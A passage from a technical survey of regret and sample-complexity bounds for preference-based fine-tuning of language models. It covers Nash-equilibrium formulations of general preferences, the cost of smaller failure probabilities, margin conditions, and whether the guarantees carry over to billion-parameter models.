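Ye and colleagues cite research on intransitive human choices and note that reward models agree with annotators only about 70% of the time. The 70% figure is weak evidence against a single reward, since noisy labels alone could explain it. They also used the same data to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two ways, as a Bradley–Terry reward model and as a model that compares two responses directly. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the comparison model scored 94.8% and the reward model scored 87.8%. Their scores on the other parts were similar. The comparison model reads both responses together, which may help it spot mistakes, so the result doesn't show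 that the preferences contain cycles.

### A game between two policies

The *general preference model* drops the reward. It assumes only a function P(x, a, a′), the probability that annotators prefer a to a′ for prompt x, with P(x, a, a′) + P(x, a′, a) = 1. Without a reward there may be no best response, so theorists define a good policy through a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the first one's payoff is

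J(π, π′) = (probability that π's response beats π′'s) − (1/eta) · KL(π, π_ref) + (1/eta) · KL(π′, π_ref).

The first player wants J to be high and the second wants it to be low, so the KL terms penalize both for leaving the reference policy. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy and J is ½. The loss of any policy π is

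loss(π) = ½ − (minimum of J(π, π′) over all opponents π′),

and regret is the sum of these losses over the rounds. If the penalty is negligible, a policy with loss ε wins at least a fraction ½ − ε of its comparisons against every other policy.

The equilibrium policy is a Gibbs policy whose "reward" is each response's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself:

π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp(eta · P(x, a, π)).

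Here P(x, a, π) is the average probability that response a beats one drawn from π. The table applies this to the cycle with eta = 10.

| Response | Reference policy | Equilibrium policy | Win rate against equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 53.8% |
| B | 50% | 46% | 48.9% |
| C | 30% | 24% | 47.3% |

A gains probability because it beats B, the most common answer. A policy that always answers A has a loss of 0.22, and its strongest opponent answers C 84% of the time. The reference policy's loss is only 0.005.

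The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so there is no closed form. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues start with a policy, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result until the policy stops changing. This worked for the values of eta they tried (1, 2 and 3). For the three-answer cycle with a uniform reference policy, the iteration becomes unstable once eta exceeds about 10.4, so weaker penalties need a more careful method.

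### What changes in the proof

The likelihood bound from the second section already applies to preference functions, so the union bound is over N preference functions. The loss is a difference in win rates, so the proof no longer divides by the slope of the logistic curve. The new difficulty is that the strongest opponent depends on both the learned policy and the unknown true preferences.

Let π be the equilibrium policy for an estimate P_est, and let π_opp be its strongest opponent under the true preferences. According to the estimate, no opponent can push J(π, ·) below ½. The KL terms are the same under the estimate and the truth, so they cancel, which leaves

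loss(π) ≤ P_est(π beats π_opp) − P_true(π beats π_opp).

The loss is therefore at most the estimation error for a single matchup. But the algorithm cannot sample from π_opp, so it needs data that makes the estimate accurate against every opponent that could be the strongest.

### Pessimism against every opponent

The offline algorithm of Ye and colleagues is pessimistic in the same way as the ones for rewards, but it takes each policy's lowest J over all opponents as well as over all preference functions still consistent with the labels. With probability at least 1 − delta,

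loss ≤ 4 · √(2 · C · ln(N/delta) / n).

C measures how well the data cover the equilibrium policy against its worst-covered opponent. In the cycle, if both responses in each comparison come from a uniform reference policy, C is at most 3. With a million candidates and delta = 0.05, the bound is then 0.40 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.04 for a million.

This coverage requirement is stricter than the one for rewards, where the data must cover only the best policy's responses. Here, an opponent that always gives a response found once in 10,000 samples can raise C to 10,000, even if the equilibrium policy almost never gives that response. Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can meet the requirement for language models. They cite an Anthropic training run in which the average probability ratio between the trained and reference policies exceeded exp(25), about 72 billion.

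### A second policy that explores

Their online algorithm therefore trains two policies. The *main agent* plays the equilibrium policy of the current estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty. The *enhancer* is the opponent against which the main agent's win rate is most uncertain, given the comparisons so far. In each round, annotators compare m pairs of responses, each pairing one from the main agent with one from the enhancer, and the algorithm then updates both policies.

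The enhancer helps because its matchup has the largest uncertainty. Its comparisons reduce that uncertainty, and the eluder dimension limits how many rounds can have high uncertainty. After enough rounds, even the enhancer's matchup must have had little uncertainty in at least one of them. No other matchup is more uncertain in that round, so the estimate is also accurate against the main agent's strongest opponent, and by the inequality above, the main agent has a small loss.

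For a version of the eluder dimension equal to d, the theorem requires T = 2d rounds with

m = 18 · T · ln(2TN/delta) / ε²

comparisons each. With probability at least 1 − delta, at least one main agent then has a loss of at most ε, and developers must use validation data to find it. For d = 10, a million candidates, delta = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this means 20 model updates and about 15 million comparisons. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes 100 times as many.

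Nothing guarantees the quality of the enhancer's own responses. Ye and colleagues suggest limiting its search to policies close to the main agent's, which makes the enhancer converge to the equilibrium as well.

For language models, a heuristic replaces the search. The main agent generates four responses, and the winner of a small tournament among them serves as the enhancer's response. After three iterations on a 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.4% for an offline method with a similar loss function and 9.3% for offline DPO. The experiment compares online with offline training, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the enhancer or of dropping the reward.

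### Greedy sampling in the game

Wu and colleagues remove the search for an enhancer. Their algorithm plays the equilibrium policy of the maximum likelihood estimate and draws the second response from the reference policy. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − delta, regret is of order

exp(eta) · d · ln(NT/delta).

The online result of Ye and colleagues implies regret of order √T, so this is a large improvement in the dependence on T. The proof deals with the opponent in two steps.

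1. It replaces the equilibrium value with something larger, the value of the best reply to π_opp. The learned policy and this reply now face the same opponent, so each response has a fixed "reward", its true win rate against π_opp. The squared-error formula from the previous section then bounds the loss by eta times the average squared difference between P_est(a, π) and P_true(a, π_opp).
2. These two win rates involve different preference functions and different opponents. The proof splits the difference into an estimation error against π and the effect of replacing π with π_opp. Both π and π_opp are Gibbs policies that respond to π, one according to the estimate and the other according to the truth. The second part is therefore small when the estimate is accurate.

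Bounded probability ratios between Gibbs policies then transfer all the errors to the pairs that annotators saw. The repeated use of these ratios is expensive. The multiplier in the proof is

4 · eta · exp(3 · eta) · (4 · eta² · exp(6 · eta) + 1),

which grows like exp(9 · eta), not the exp(eta) in the theorem. At eta = 1, it is about 130,000, whereas the corresponding multiplier for Bradley–Terry comparisons is 80. With d = 10, a million candidates and delta = 0.05, the regret bound falls below one per round only after about 45 million rounds.

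The symmetry of the game offers a shorter route. When π plays against itself, J is ½, the same as at the equilibrium. The loss of π therefore equals the amount an opponent gains by switching from π to π_opp. For that opponent, π is a fixed rival, so the problem has only one player, and the reward of a response is its true win rate against π. The learned policy is the Gibbs policy for the estimated win rates. The formula from the previous section thus applies directly:

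loss(π) ≤ (eta/2) · (largest variance of the error in the win rates against π).

The largest variance is again taken over the Gibbs policies between the estimate and the truth. In the cycle, if the algorithm estimates 50% for every pair, it plays the reference policy. The formula then gives 0.0056, close to the true loss of 0.0050.

Moving from these Gibbs policies to the reference policy introduces a single factor of exp(eta). With the paper's other constants unchanged, the multiplier becomes eta · exp(eta), or 2.7 at eta = 1. The stated order is therefore correct up to a factor of eta, although the published proof doesn't establish it.

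Wang and colleagues also extend their greedy bound without the eluder dimension to general preferences.

### Bilinear preferences

Lee and colleagues study a more specific model. Each response has a vector φ of d known features, and

P(a beats a′) = μ(φᵀ Θ φ′),

where μ is the logistic function or a similar curve. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of φᵀ Θ φ′, and the unknown matrix Θ has rank at most 2r. Two features and r = 1 are enough for the cycle, with A, B and C placed at equal angles around a circle. A linear Bradley–Terry reward also fits with r = 1 if one feature is constant.

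Their proof uses the symmetry of the game in a way that doesn't depend on the KL penalty. The average estimation error is exactly zero when π plays against itself, because both the estimate and the truth give ½. The error can therefore be large only against an opponent far from π. But such an opponent pays a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from π, so it can be the strongest only if π has a large loss. For a distance D and a typical error e, and ignoring constants, the proof combines

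loss ≤ e · D and D² ≤ eta · loss,

which gives loss ≤ eta · e². The argument works for any strongly convex penalty, including the chi-squared penalty and negative entropy, and it avoids the exponential in eta.

The error e now allows for every possible opponent, so the data must cover all directions in feature space. Lee and colleagues assume an exploration policy under which the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is at least C_min. 1/C_min is at least d when the features have length at most 1.

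They analyse two algorithms. Greedy sampling draws the first response from the equilibrium policy of the current estimate and the second from the exploration policy. With probability at least 1 − delta, its regret is of order

min(eta · d⁴ · ln²T / C_min, d² · √(T/C_min) · ln T),

up to factors that depend on the slope of μ. *Explore-then-commit* draws both responses from the exploration policy for T₀ rounds, fits a low-rank matrix, and then uses one policy for the remaining rounds. Exploration costs about T₀ in regret, and the loss in each later round is of order 1/T₀ because it is quadratic in the error. Balancing the two gives regret of order √(eta · r · T) / C_min². A second choice of T₀ gives r^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / C_min^(4/3), which doesn't depend on eta and is smaller when the penalty is very weak.

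The next table uses d = 10, r = 1, eta = 1 and the best possible C_min of 1/10. It leaves out constants, the slope and the logarithm in the second algorithm's bound.

| Rounds | Greedy sampling | Explore-then-commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.6 million | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 34 million | 3.2 million |
| 1 trillion | 64 million | 100 million |

Greedy sampling has the better rate in T, but its bound is smaller only after several hundred billion rounds. The paper describes the second algorithm's bound as having no polynomial factors in d apart from its dependence on C_min. But 1/C_min is at least d, so the bound still grows at least as fast as d². The theorem also requires T to be at least of order d⁵ · r.

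### When a reward does exist

The game is still well defined if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it leads to a different policy. The table uses the original sky example, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy, eta = 10 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.04% |
| Gibbs policy, eta = 2.5 | 41.9% | 49.5% | 8.5% |
| Game equilibrium, eta = 10 | 41.5% | 49.5% | 9.0% |

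When reward differences are small, the win rate changes by about a quarter of the difference, so the equilibrium at eta = 10 resembles the Gibbs policy at eta = 2.5. Comparing the two kinds of bound at the same eta is therefore misleading. Ye and colleagues note that using the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), as the payoff would recover the usual reward objective exactly.

A small loss in the game also limits the loss in reward. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the rewards span a range R_max. One possible opponent always gives the best response, so a policy with loss ε wins at least a fraction ½ − ε of its comparisons against that response. Because the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows, the average lost reward is at most

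R_max · ε / (σ(R_max) − ½).

This is 4.3 · ε for a range of 1 and 20 · ε for a range of 10. The conversion avoids the exponential factor because it compares the policy with the best response instead of a poor one.

The exponential can reappear in the number of comparisons needed to reach ε. For linear Bradley–Terry rewards, the uncertainty bound of Ye and colleagues contains a factor of 1 + exp(B), where B limits the size of the rewards. A general class of preferences, which allows cycles, can also be much harder to learn. If the reward is linear in d features, the KL-UCB bound is of order eta · d², up to logarithms, while the greedy bound for bilinear preferences is at least of order eta · d⁵. For ten features, the extra d³ is a factor of 1,000, and it applies even if the preferences contain no cycles.

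## What does a smaller failure probability cost?

Most of the examples so far allow a bound to fail with probability 0.05. A developer whose model serves millions of people may want a failure probability of one in a million. In the running example, with N = 1,000,000 candidates and n = 10,000 comparisons, the bound on the root-mean-square error of the estimated preference probabilities is √(2 · ln(N/delta)/n), where delta is the failure probability. Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.000001 raises the bound from 0.058 to 0.074, so a 50,000-fold drop in the failure probability loosens the bound by only 28%. Keeping the bound at 0.058 would take about 16,400 comparisons.

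### Where delta enters a bound

In this example, ln(N/delta) equals ln N + ln(1/delta), so the class size and the confidence level contribute separate terms. The confidence ellipsoid for linear rewards similarly has d + ln(1/delta) in its squared radius. This radius depends on a single random quantity, the squared length of the label noise in d dimensions, which has a mean of order d and is rarely much larger. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier proofs for dueling bandits had worse logarithmic factors because they needed a union bound. With 1,000 features, reducing delta from 0.05 to 0.000001 raises d + ln(1/delta) by about 1%.

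Online regret bounds instead multiply the two quantities, as in d · ln(N/delta), where d is the eluder dimension. Under the likelihood bound, surviving candidates can disagree on past queries by a total of order ln(N/delta), and the eluder argument allows errors of that size along each of d independent directions. A smaller delta therefore increases the allowed error in every direction. The product may overstate the effect on regret, since the true reward is unlikely to lie at the edge of the confidence set in all directions at once.

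Azuma's inequality adds a separate term of order √(T · ln(1/delta)). *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that a proof about expected regret can ignore the differences it bounds, because they have mean zero.

| Quantity | delta = 0.05 | delta = 0.000001 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference error, a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons | 0.058 | 0.074 | 28% |
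| √(d + ln(1/delta)), d = 10 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Main term of online regret, a million rounds, d = 10 | 373,000 | 478,000 | 28% |
| Azuma term, a million rounds | 5,400 | 10,800 | 98% |

### Why the logarithm is necessary

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B either 55% or 45% of the time. An algorithm sees n independent comparisons and must decide which rate is correct, with an error probability of at most delta in either case.

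Let P and Q be the probabilities of a sequence of n labels in the two cases. Whatever the algorithm answers for a given sequence, the answer is wrong in one of the cases. Its two error probabilities therefore add up to at least the sum of min(P, Q) over all sequences, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds this sum from below:

2 · delta ≥ sum of min(P, Q) ≥ ½ · (sum of √(P · Q))² ≥ ½ · exp(−KL(P, Q)).

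The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to √(min · max), since the larger probabilities sum to at most 2. The last step is Jensen's inequality. Each comparison adds 0.1 · ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.0201 to the KL divergence, so

n ≥ ln(1/(4 · delta)) / 0.0201.

In the other direction, a majority vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−n/200), by Hoeffding's inequality.

| Number of comparisons | delta = 0.05 | delta = 0.000001 |
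|---|---|---|
| Every method needs at least (Bretagnolle–Huber) | about 80 | about 619 |
| A majority vote needs (binomial calculation) | about 270 | about 2,250 |
| A majority vote needs at most (Hoeffding) | 600 | 2,764 |

The values in all three rows grow in proportion to ln(1/delta) once delta is small. Skipping Jensen's inequality would double the lower bounds, to about 160 and 1,237, because the square of the sum of √(P · Q) is exactly 0.99ⁿ.

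The lower bound also applies to regret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. Without a KL penalty, a policy with regret below 0.1 must give the better response more than half the time, so we can identify the better response by checking which one the policy gives more often. An algorithm that guarantees regret below 0.1 with probability 1 − delta therefore needs at least as many comparisons as the test does.

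### Converting between the two kinds of guarantee

A high-probability bound easily gives a bound on expected regret. If regret is at most B(delta) with probability 1 − delta, and never more than 1 per round, then

expected regret ≤ B(delta) + delta · T.

With delta = 1/T, the last term is 1. For a million candidates and 10,000 rounds, ln(NT/delta) is 26.0 at delta = 0.05 and 32.2 at delta = 1/T, which is 24% higher. If the algorithm takes delta as an input, it has to run with delta = 1/T for the conversion to hold.

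The conversion to expected regret adds less to the bound when one algorithm satisfies it for every delta. If the algorithm's regret is at most a + b · ln(1/delta) with probability 1 − delta, for all delta, then its expected regret is at most a + b. For example, the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues has a bound of the form c · ln(NT/delta), where c does not depend on delta, so its expected regret is at most c · (ln(NT) + 1).

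Converting a bound on expected loss into a high-probability bound weakens it much more than the reverse conversion does. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative loss with mean m reaches m/delta with probability at most delta. An expected suboptimality of 0.01 therefore gives a bound of 0.2 at delta = 0.05, but 10,000 at delta = 0.000001, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

This can be a limit of the problem itself, not only a weakness of Markov's inequality. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) studies bandits with numerical rewards in which A of the K options are equally good and the rest are worse. Expected regret can then be as low as order √T · (K − A)/K, up to logarithms. But for any algorithm that comes close to this rate, there is a problem on which regret reaches order √T, up to logarithms, with probability of order (K − A)/K. With 990 optimal options out of 1,000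 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, mean regret is about 10, but about 1% of runs have a regret of 1,000. When nearly all options are optimal, multiplying the low expected rate by a power of ln(1/delta) therefore cannot give a valid high-probability bound.

If only the final policy matters, a developer can restore the logarithmic dependence by repeating the whole procedure:

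1. Run the algorithm k times on separate data. Each run has at least a 50% chance of losing no more than twice the expected loss, so the probability that every run does worse is at most 2^(−k). Reserving half of delta for this step, 6 runs are enough for delta = 0.05 and 21 for delta = 0.000001.
2. Compare the resulting policies in pairs on fresh prompts, and choose the one whose lowest observed win rate is highest.

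A policy with a small loss cannot be beaten by a wide margin by any other policy, and a policy that nearly ties with a good one must be good itself. For Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, if every observed win rate is within e of its true value, the chosen policy's loss is at most 4.3 times the expected loss plus 8.7 · e. With e = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 530,000 comparisons in the second step at delta = 0.05 and about 22 million at delta = 0.000001, an increase by a factor of about 40, compared with the factor of 50,000 from Markov's inequality.

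Repetition does not help with cumulative regret in a live product, because users have already received the responses from the bad runs.

### One delta or all of them

The bound for greedy sampling holds for the same algorithm at every delta, whereas KL-UCB and XPO need a different setting for each delta. A guarantee for every delta is more useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which failure probability will matter, but in some problems it must be looser than a guarantee for a single delta.

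The clearest results concern *adversarial* bandits, where an opponent can change each option's losses arbitrarily from round to round. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) proves that with K options and a single fixed delta, no strategy can guarantee regret below order √(K · T · ln(1/delta)). It also proves that any algorithm with expected regret of order √(K · T) has high-probability regret of at least order √(K · T) · ln(1/delta) on some sequence of losses.

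Together with the conversion above, this implies that no bound of order √(K · T) · ln(1/delta)^p with p below 1 can hold for all delta at once. Integrating such a bound over delta would give expected regret of order √(K · T), which would force the full factor of ln(1/delta). *Explore no more* (2015) gives upper bounds that match up to a logarithm of K. They are linear in ln(1/delta) when they hold for all delta at once, and grow with its square root when the algorithm can tune its parameters to one delta. Reducing delta from 0.05 to 0.000001 multiplies ln(1/delta) by 4.6 and its square root by 2.1.

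In preference learning the true reward usually stays fixed, so these theorems do not apply directly. But Simchi-Levi and colleagues find a similar limit for bandits with fixed mean rewards. If an algorithm's worst-case expected regret is of order √T, then on some problems the probability of regret above x cannot fall much faster than exp(−x/√T), ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting this probability equal to delta gives x = √T · ln(1/delta), so regret again grows linearly in ln(1/delta).

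### The price of rare disasters

The same paper derives how much higher expected regret must be to make very bad runs rare. The results are for bandits with numerical rewards, without comparisons or a KL penalty. Expected regret grows like T^α in the worst case over all problems and like T^β on any fixed problem. Standard upper confidence bound algorithms have α = ½ and β = 0, ignoring logarithmic factors.

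When the algorithm knows T, the lowest achievable probability of a large regret on a fixed problem is roughly exp(−T^β). With β = 0, the probability of regret proportional to T falls only like a power of T rather than exponentially. With β = ½ and 10,000 rounds, the probability of a large regret is roughly exp(−100), which is practically zero. However, regret on a fixed problem then grows like √T instead of ln T, although the worst-case order can stay at √T.

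An algorithm with very low regret rarely tries options that look bad, so it may abandon the best option after a run of poor results. Its regret is then proportional to T. The probability that the best option gives poor results the first n times falls exponentially in n. If the algorithm abandons an option after about ln T poor results, it makes this mistake with a probability that is a power of 1/T. If it tries the option about √T times first, the probability is exponentially small in √T, but the additional tries add to the regret whenever the option really is bad.

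Simchi-Levi and colleagues achieve the best possible tail with *successive elimination*, which tries all remaining options in turn and drops one when its results are clearly worse than another's. After n tries, the usual uncertainty allowance is proportional to √(ln T/n). They replace it with the smaller of

(T/K)^α · √(ln T)/n and √(T^β · ln T/n),

each multiplied by a constant. For α = β = ½, two options and 10,000 rounds, the second expression is ten times the usual allowance. It protects the best option from elimination after a few unlucky results. If the constants are equal, the first expression takes over after 50 tries and shrinks faster, so the algorithm does not keep testing bad options for too long.

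If the algorithm doesn't know T, the best exponent on a fixed problem is x^β instead of T^β, where x is the size of the regret. For β = ½ and T = 10,000 rounds, a regret of 1,000 has an exponent of about 32 instead of 100.

A Gibbs policy avoids the cause of these failures. It never stops sampling any response that the reference policy gives, so the number of labels on each of these responses grows in proportion to T.

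### Errors that become exponentially rare

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses this steady supply of labels but changes the measure of regret to *temperature-zero regret*, the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. This regret is zero once the estimate ranks the best response first, even if the estimated rewards are inaccurate, whereas regularized regret falls to zero only when the whole policy is right.

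If the best response has a clear lead over the second-best, the probability of ranking the wrong response first falls exponentially. In the original "Why is the sky blue?" example, response A leads B by 0.3, so annotators prefer A in 57.4% of comparisons. Any candidate reward that doesn't rank A above B predicts that they prefer A in at most 50%. The squared Hellinger distance h² from the second section is therefore at least 0.0028 for this pair. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, 20% of comparisons are between A and B, so the average h² per comparison is at least 0.00056. A candidate that ranks C above A is even further from the truth.

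The likelihood argument now gives more than a bound on the estimation error. With each comparison, the mean of the square root of a wrong candidate's likelihood ratio shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − 0.00056. Maximum likelihood can select the candidate only if this ratio is at least 1, which by Markov's inequality has a probability of at most exp(−0.00056 · n). The union bound over N candidates gives

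P(the estimate ranks a wrong response first) ≤ N · exp(−0.00056 · n).

With a million candidates, this bound puts the probability of any loss below 0.05 after about 30,100 comparisons and below 0.000001 after about 49,500. The general offline bound in the fourth section still allows a loss of 0.082 after a million comparisons, because it must also cover problems in which the best response is only slightly better than the second best.

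The required number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the lead. If A led B by only 0.03, the required number would be about 100 times larger, or 3 million for delta = 0.05. The reference policy must also produce the leading responses often enough. If it produced A once in 10,000 attempts instead of 20% of the time, comparisons between A and B would be 2,000 times rarer.

### Adding up the errors

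In Kang's online algorithm, both responses come from the current Gibbs policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, each pair therefore appears at least exp(−2 · eta) times as often as under the reference policy, and the error probability after t rounds is at most

N · exp(−c · t), with c = 0.00056 · exp(−2 · eta).

At eta = 1, c is about 0.000076. To bound the expected number of rounds in which the estimate ranks a wrong response first, add up these probabilities, counting each as at most 1. The first ln(N)/c rounds contribute at most 1 each, and the remaining terms form a geometric series with a sum of about 1/c. The total is about

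(ln N + 1)/c,

or 196,000 rounds for a million candidates. Each such round loses at most 0.8, so the expected temperature-zero regret is at most about 157,000, however many rounds follow.

Kang proves a result of this kind for finite classes of general preferences, measuring the loss in win rates. The theorem's total is 1 + (N − 1)/(exp(c) − 1), which would be about 13 billion here, because the theorem adds up the exponentials without capping each probability at 1. The main theorem, which is for rewards, applies this cap.

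A high-probability version follows from Ville's inequality, which covers all later rounds at once. With probability at least 1 − delta, the estimate never ranks a wrong response first after round ln(N/delta)/c. This is round 223,000 for delta = 0.05 and round 366,000 for delta = 0.000001. The algorithm doesn't use delta, so both bounds apply to it unchanged.

The bound is constant in T but grows exponentially in eta. At eta = 10, it guarantees only that the expected number of wrong rounds stays below about 13 trillion. Temperature-zero regret also doesn't count the responses that annotators or users see during training. At eta = 1, those responses lose about 0.31 on average, even after the estimate has settled on A.

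### How much does the margin condition assume?

Kang's main theorems cover infinite reward classes under a stronger condition. For essentially every prompt, every candidate reward, not only the true one, must have a single best response that leads all others by at least a fixed margin. The expected temperature-zero regret from n offline comparisons then shrinks exponentially in n, so reaching an expected regret of ε takes on the order of ln(1/ε) comparisons instead of 1/ε.

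This condition is more restrictive than it looks. Kang's proof shows that two candidates must agree on the best responses if their rewards differ everywhere by less than half the minimum lead. The best responses therefore cannot change along any continuous path of candidates within the class. A linear reward model whose parameters fill a ball would satisfy the condition only if all its candidates agreed on the best responses before anyone collected a label. The theorem is thus informative only for classes that fall into separate pieces. In the sky example, a lead in the true reward was enough because there was only one prompt and three responses.

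The general theorem's constants are also much worse. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, so the exponential rate is proportional to the square of the gap in average log-loss between right and wrong candidates, and that gap is roughly proportional to the square of the lead. In the sky example, comparisons between A and B give a gap of about 0.0022. At delta = 0.05, the formula would then require more than 3 billion comparisons, compared with 30,100 from the Hellinger argument.

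Kang also ran simulations with six responses, in which the best response led by at least 0.27 on every prompt and by 1.9 on average. For eta between 1 and 3, the loss of the top-ranked response, averaged over 50 runs, fell almost to zero well before round 100. Offline, an exponential curve fitted the average loss between 100 and 1,000 comparisons better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 versus 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). This is weak evidence for an exponential rate, because the exponential curve had two adjustable parameters and the other had one. As Kang acknowledges, the fitted class violates the margin condition because it includes a reward that ties all six responses. The theorems as stated therefore cannot explain the fast learning in these simulations, although the large lead of the true best response could.

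## Do the guarantees apply to language models as they are trained?

In the running example, one of a million candidate rewards is exactly right, annotators follow the assumed model, and the algorithm finds the best fit. A developer who trains a language model can't count on any of these conditions.

### Seven billion parameters

A model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has N = 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so ln N is about 78 billion. With n comparisons, the likelihood bound on the root-mean-square error in preference probabilities is √(2 · ln(N/delta)/n). Always predicting 50% gives an error of at most 0.5, and the bound falls below 0.5 only after about 620 billion comparisons. The failure probability delta has little effect on the bound, since lowering it from 0.05 to one in a million adds only about 11 to ln(N/delta), which is about 78 billion.

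The same formula shows how small a class has to be. With 10,000 comparisons, an error bound of 5.8 percentage points allows about a million candidates. Picking one of them takes 20 bits, slightly more than one 16-bit parameter holds. With a million comparisons, the same error bound would allow about 2,400 bits, or 150 such parameters.

Counting every setting separately is too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues point out that covering numbers can replace N, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that this changes only logarithmic factors. That is true of the formula, but the 78 billion is itself the logarithmic factor for a neural network.

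Freezing most of the network shrinks the class much more. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) trains only a linear output layer on top of a frozen LLaMA2-7B and proves that the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most d · ln(1 + 4B/ε), where d is the number of features in the model's last layer and B limits the length of the parameter vector. For LLaMA2-7B, d = 4,096. With B = 1 and the 9,600 comparisons in Jia's experiments, the logarithm is at most about 43,000. The resulting error bound is 3.0, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. A constant guess of 50% is never wrong by more than 0.5, and the bound would fall below that only with about 470,000 comparisons.

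Even a dimension of 4,096 may overstate the difficulty if responses differ mainly in a few directions. The self-normalized bound for linear rewards contains the term d · ln(1 + tL²/(d · b)), which is an upper limit on the sum of ln(1 + s_i/b) over all directions i, where s_i is the total squared size of past queries in direction i. With 10,000 unit-length queries, b = 1, and s_i falling off like 1/i², the sum is about 240, while the upper limit is 5,060. Using the sum instead of the limit shrinks the error bound by a factor of about four. Quantities like this sum are called *effective dimensions*.

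The known results for networks that train all their layers require special conditions. Verma and colleagues prove regret bounds for neural dueling bandits in terms of an effective dimension, but their network must be so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. The theorem does not show whether a language model behaves this way during preference training.

The eluder dimension used in some online bounds can also be enormous, even for a simple reward. Take the reward max(0, θ · x − ½), a single unit of a common type of neural network, where θ and x have length 1 and 4,096 coordinates. Random directions in this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a union bound over pairs shows that about 10¹¹¹ directions can have pairwise dot products below ½. If θ points in one of these directions, the response in that direction gets a positive reward and the responses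 in all the others get zero, as in the earlier example with a million favourite responses. The eluder dimension is therefore at least about 10¹¹¹, even though the logarithm of the covering number is only in the tens of thousands. Real responses may never occupy most of these directions, but a smaller bound would require proving that.

### When no candidate is right

Realizability is less plausible for a smaller reward class. For example, a linear layer on frozen features can represent the true reward only if that reward is linear in the features learned in pretraining.

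Hong and colleagues drop this assumption for a version of KL-UCB that learns from numerical ratings. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate in the class. With probability at least 1 − delta, their regret bound is of order

eta · [d · ln(NT/delta) + T · ζ²].

The first term is the earlier bound for realizable classes. The second arises because the algorithm adds ζ to its uncertainty bonus. The loss in each round is at most of order eta times an average squared bonus, so the extra ζ adds about eta · ζ² to the bound every round, however much the algorithm has learned.

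Some loss is permanent. In the sky example with eta = 1, setting A's reward to 0.8 instead of 0.9 causes a loss of 0.0010 per round. If no candidate comes closer than that, an algorithm that has found the best candidate still loses 10 over the next 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over the next million.

The theorem's settings don't seem to support a second term as small as T · ζ². The uncertainty formula divides the disagreement between candidates by at least √λ, where λ must be at least of order T · ζ², but the algorithm multiplies the result by only about √ln(NT/delta). With ζ = 0.1, a million candidates and a million rounds, the first bonus is roughly 0.15, up to constants. The first estimate could be wrong by nearly 1, so adding 0.15 does not make it optimistic. A multiplier of order √λ would fix the argument, but the second term would become d · T · ζ².

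The requirement on ζ is also strict because it covers every possible response, including gibberish. If the best candidate is accurate on sensible answers but badly wrong about one absurd string, ζ is large and the bound is useless. The algorithm must also be given ζ, but Hong and colleagues suggest running copies with different guesses and selecting among them. For tasks with H steps, the second term becomes eta · H³ · T · ζ², which is 1,000 times larger for ten steps than for one. Hong and colleagues leave the extension to preference labels for future work.

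### When annotators deviate from the ideal

The labels can also be systematically wrong. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies M sources of labels, such as annotators, experts and reward models. In each of K episodes, the learner pairs a trajectory from its current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, and every source labels the pair. An ideal judge would prefer the first trajectory with some probability p. Each source's probability can differ from p, but for each source the absolute differences add up to at most ω over the K episodes. Regret is the loss in win rate against the reference policy, according to the ideal judge.

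For linear rewards with d features and known transitions, as in text generation, their algorithm has regret of order

d · √(K/M) + d · ω,

up to logarithms, with probability at least 1 − 2 · delta. If the algorithm must also learn how actions change the situation, the bound gains a term that grows like √K and does not shrink with M, since all the sources label the same pair of trajectories.

They also prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least order max(√(K/M), ω) on some problem, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof for the ω term uses two responses. The ideal judge prefers one of them to the reference in a fraction ½ + ω/K of comparisons and the other in exactly half, but every source labels by flipping a fair coin. The labels contain no information about which response is better, however many sources there are, so the learner can only guess. With K = 10,000 and ω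 = 500, the better response has a 55% win rate. Either response could be the better one, and in at least one of these two cases the expected regret is 250 or more.

Over 10,000 episodes, ω = 500 is an average deviation of five percentage points, which is small for human judgment. With four sources, √(K/M) is 50, so the deviation term is ten times as large. Average regret goes to zero only if the average deviation does too, which does not happen when annotators have a stable bias.

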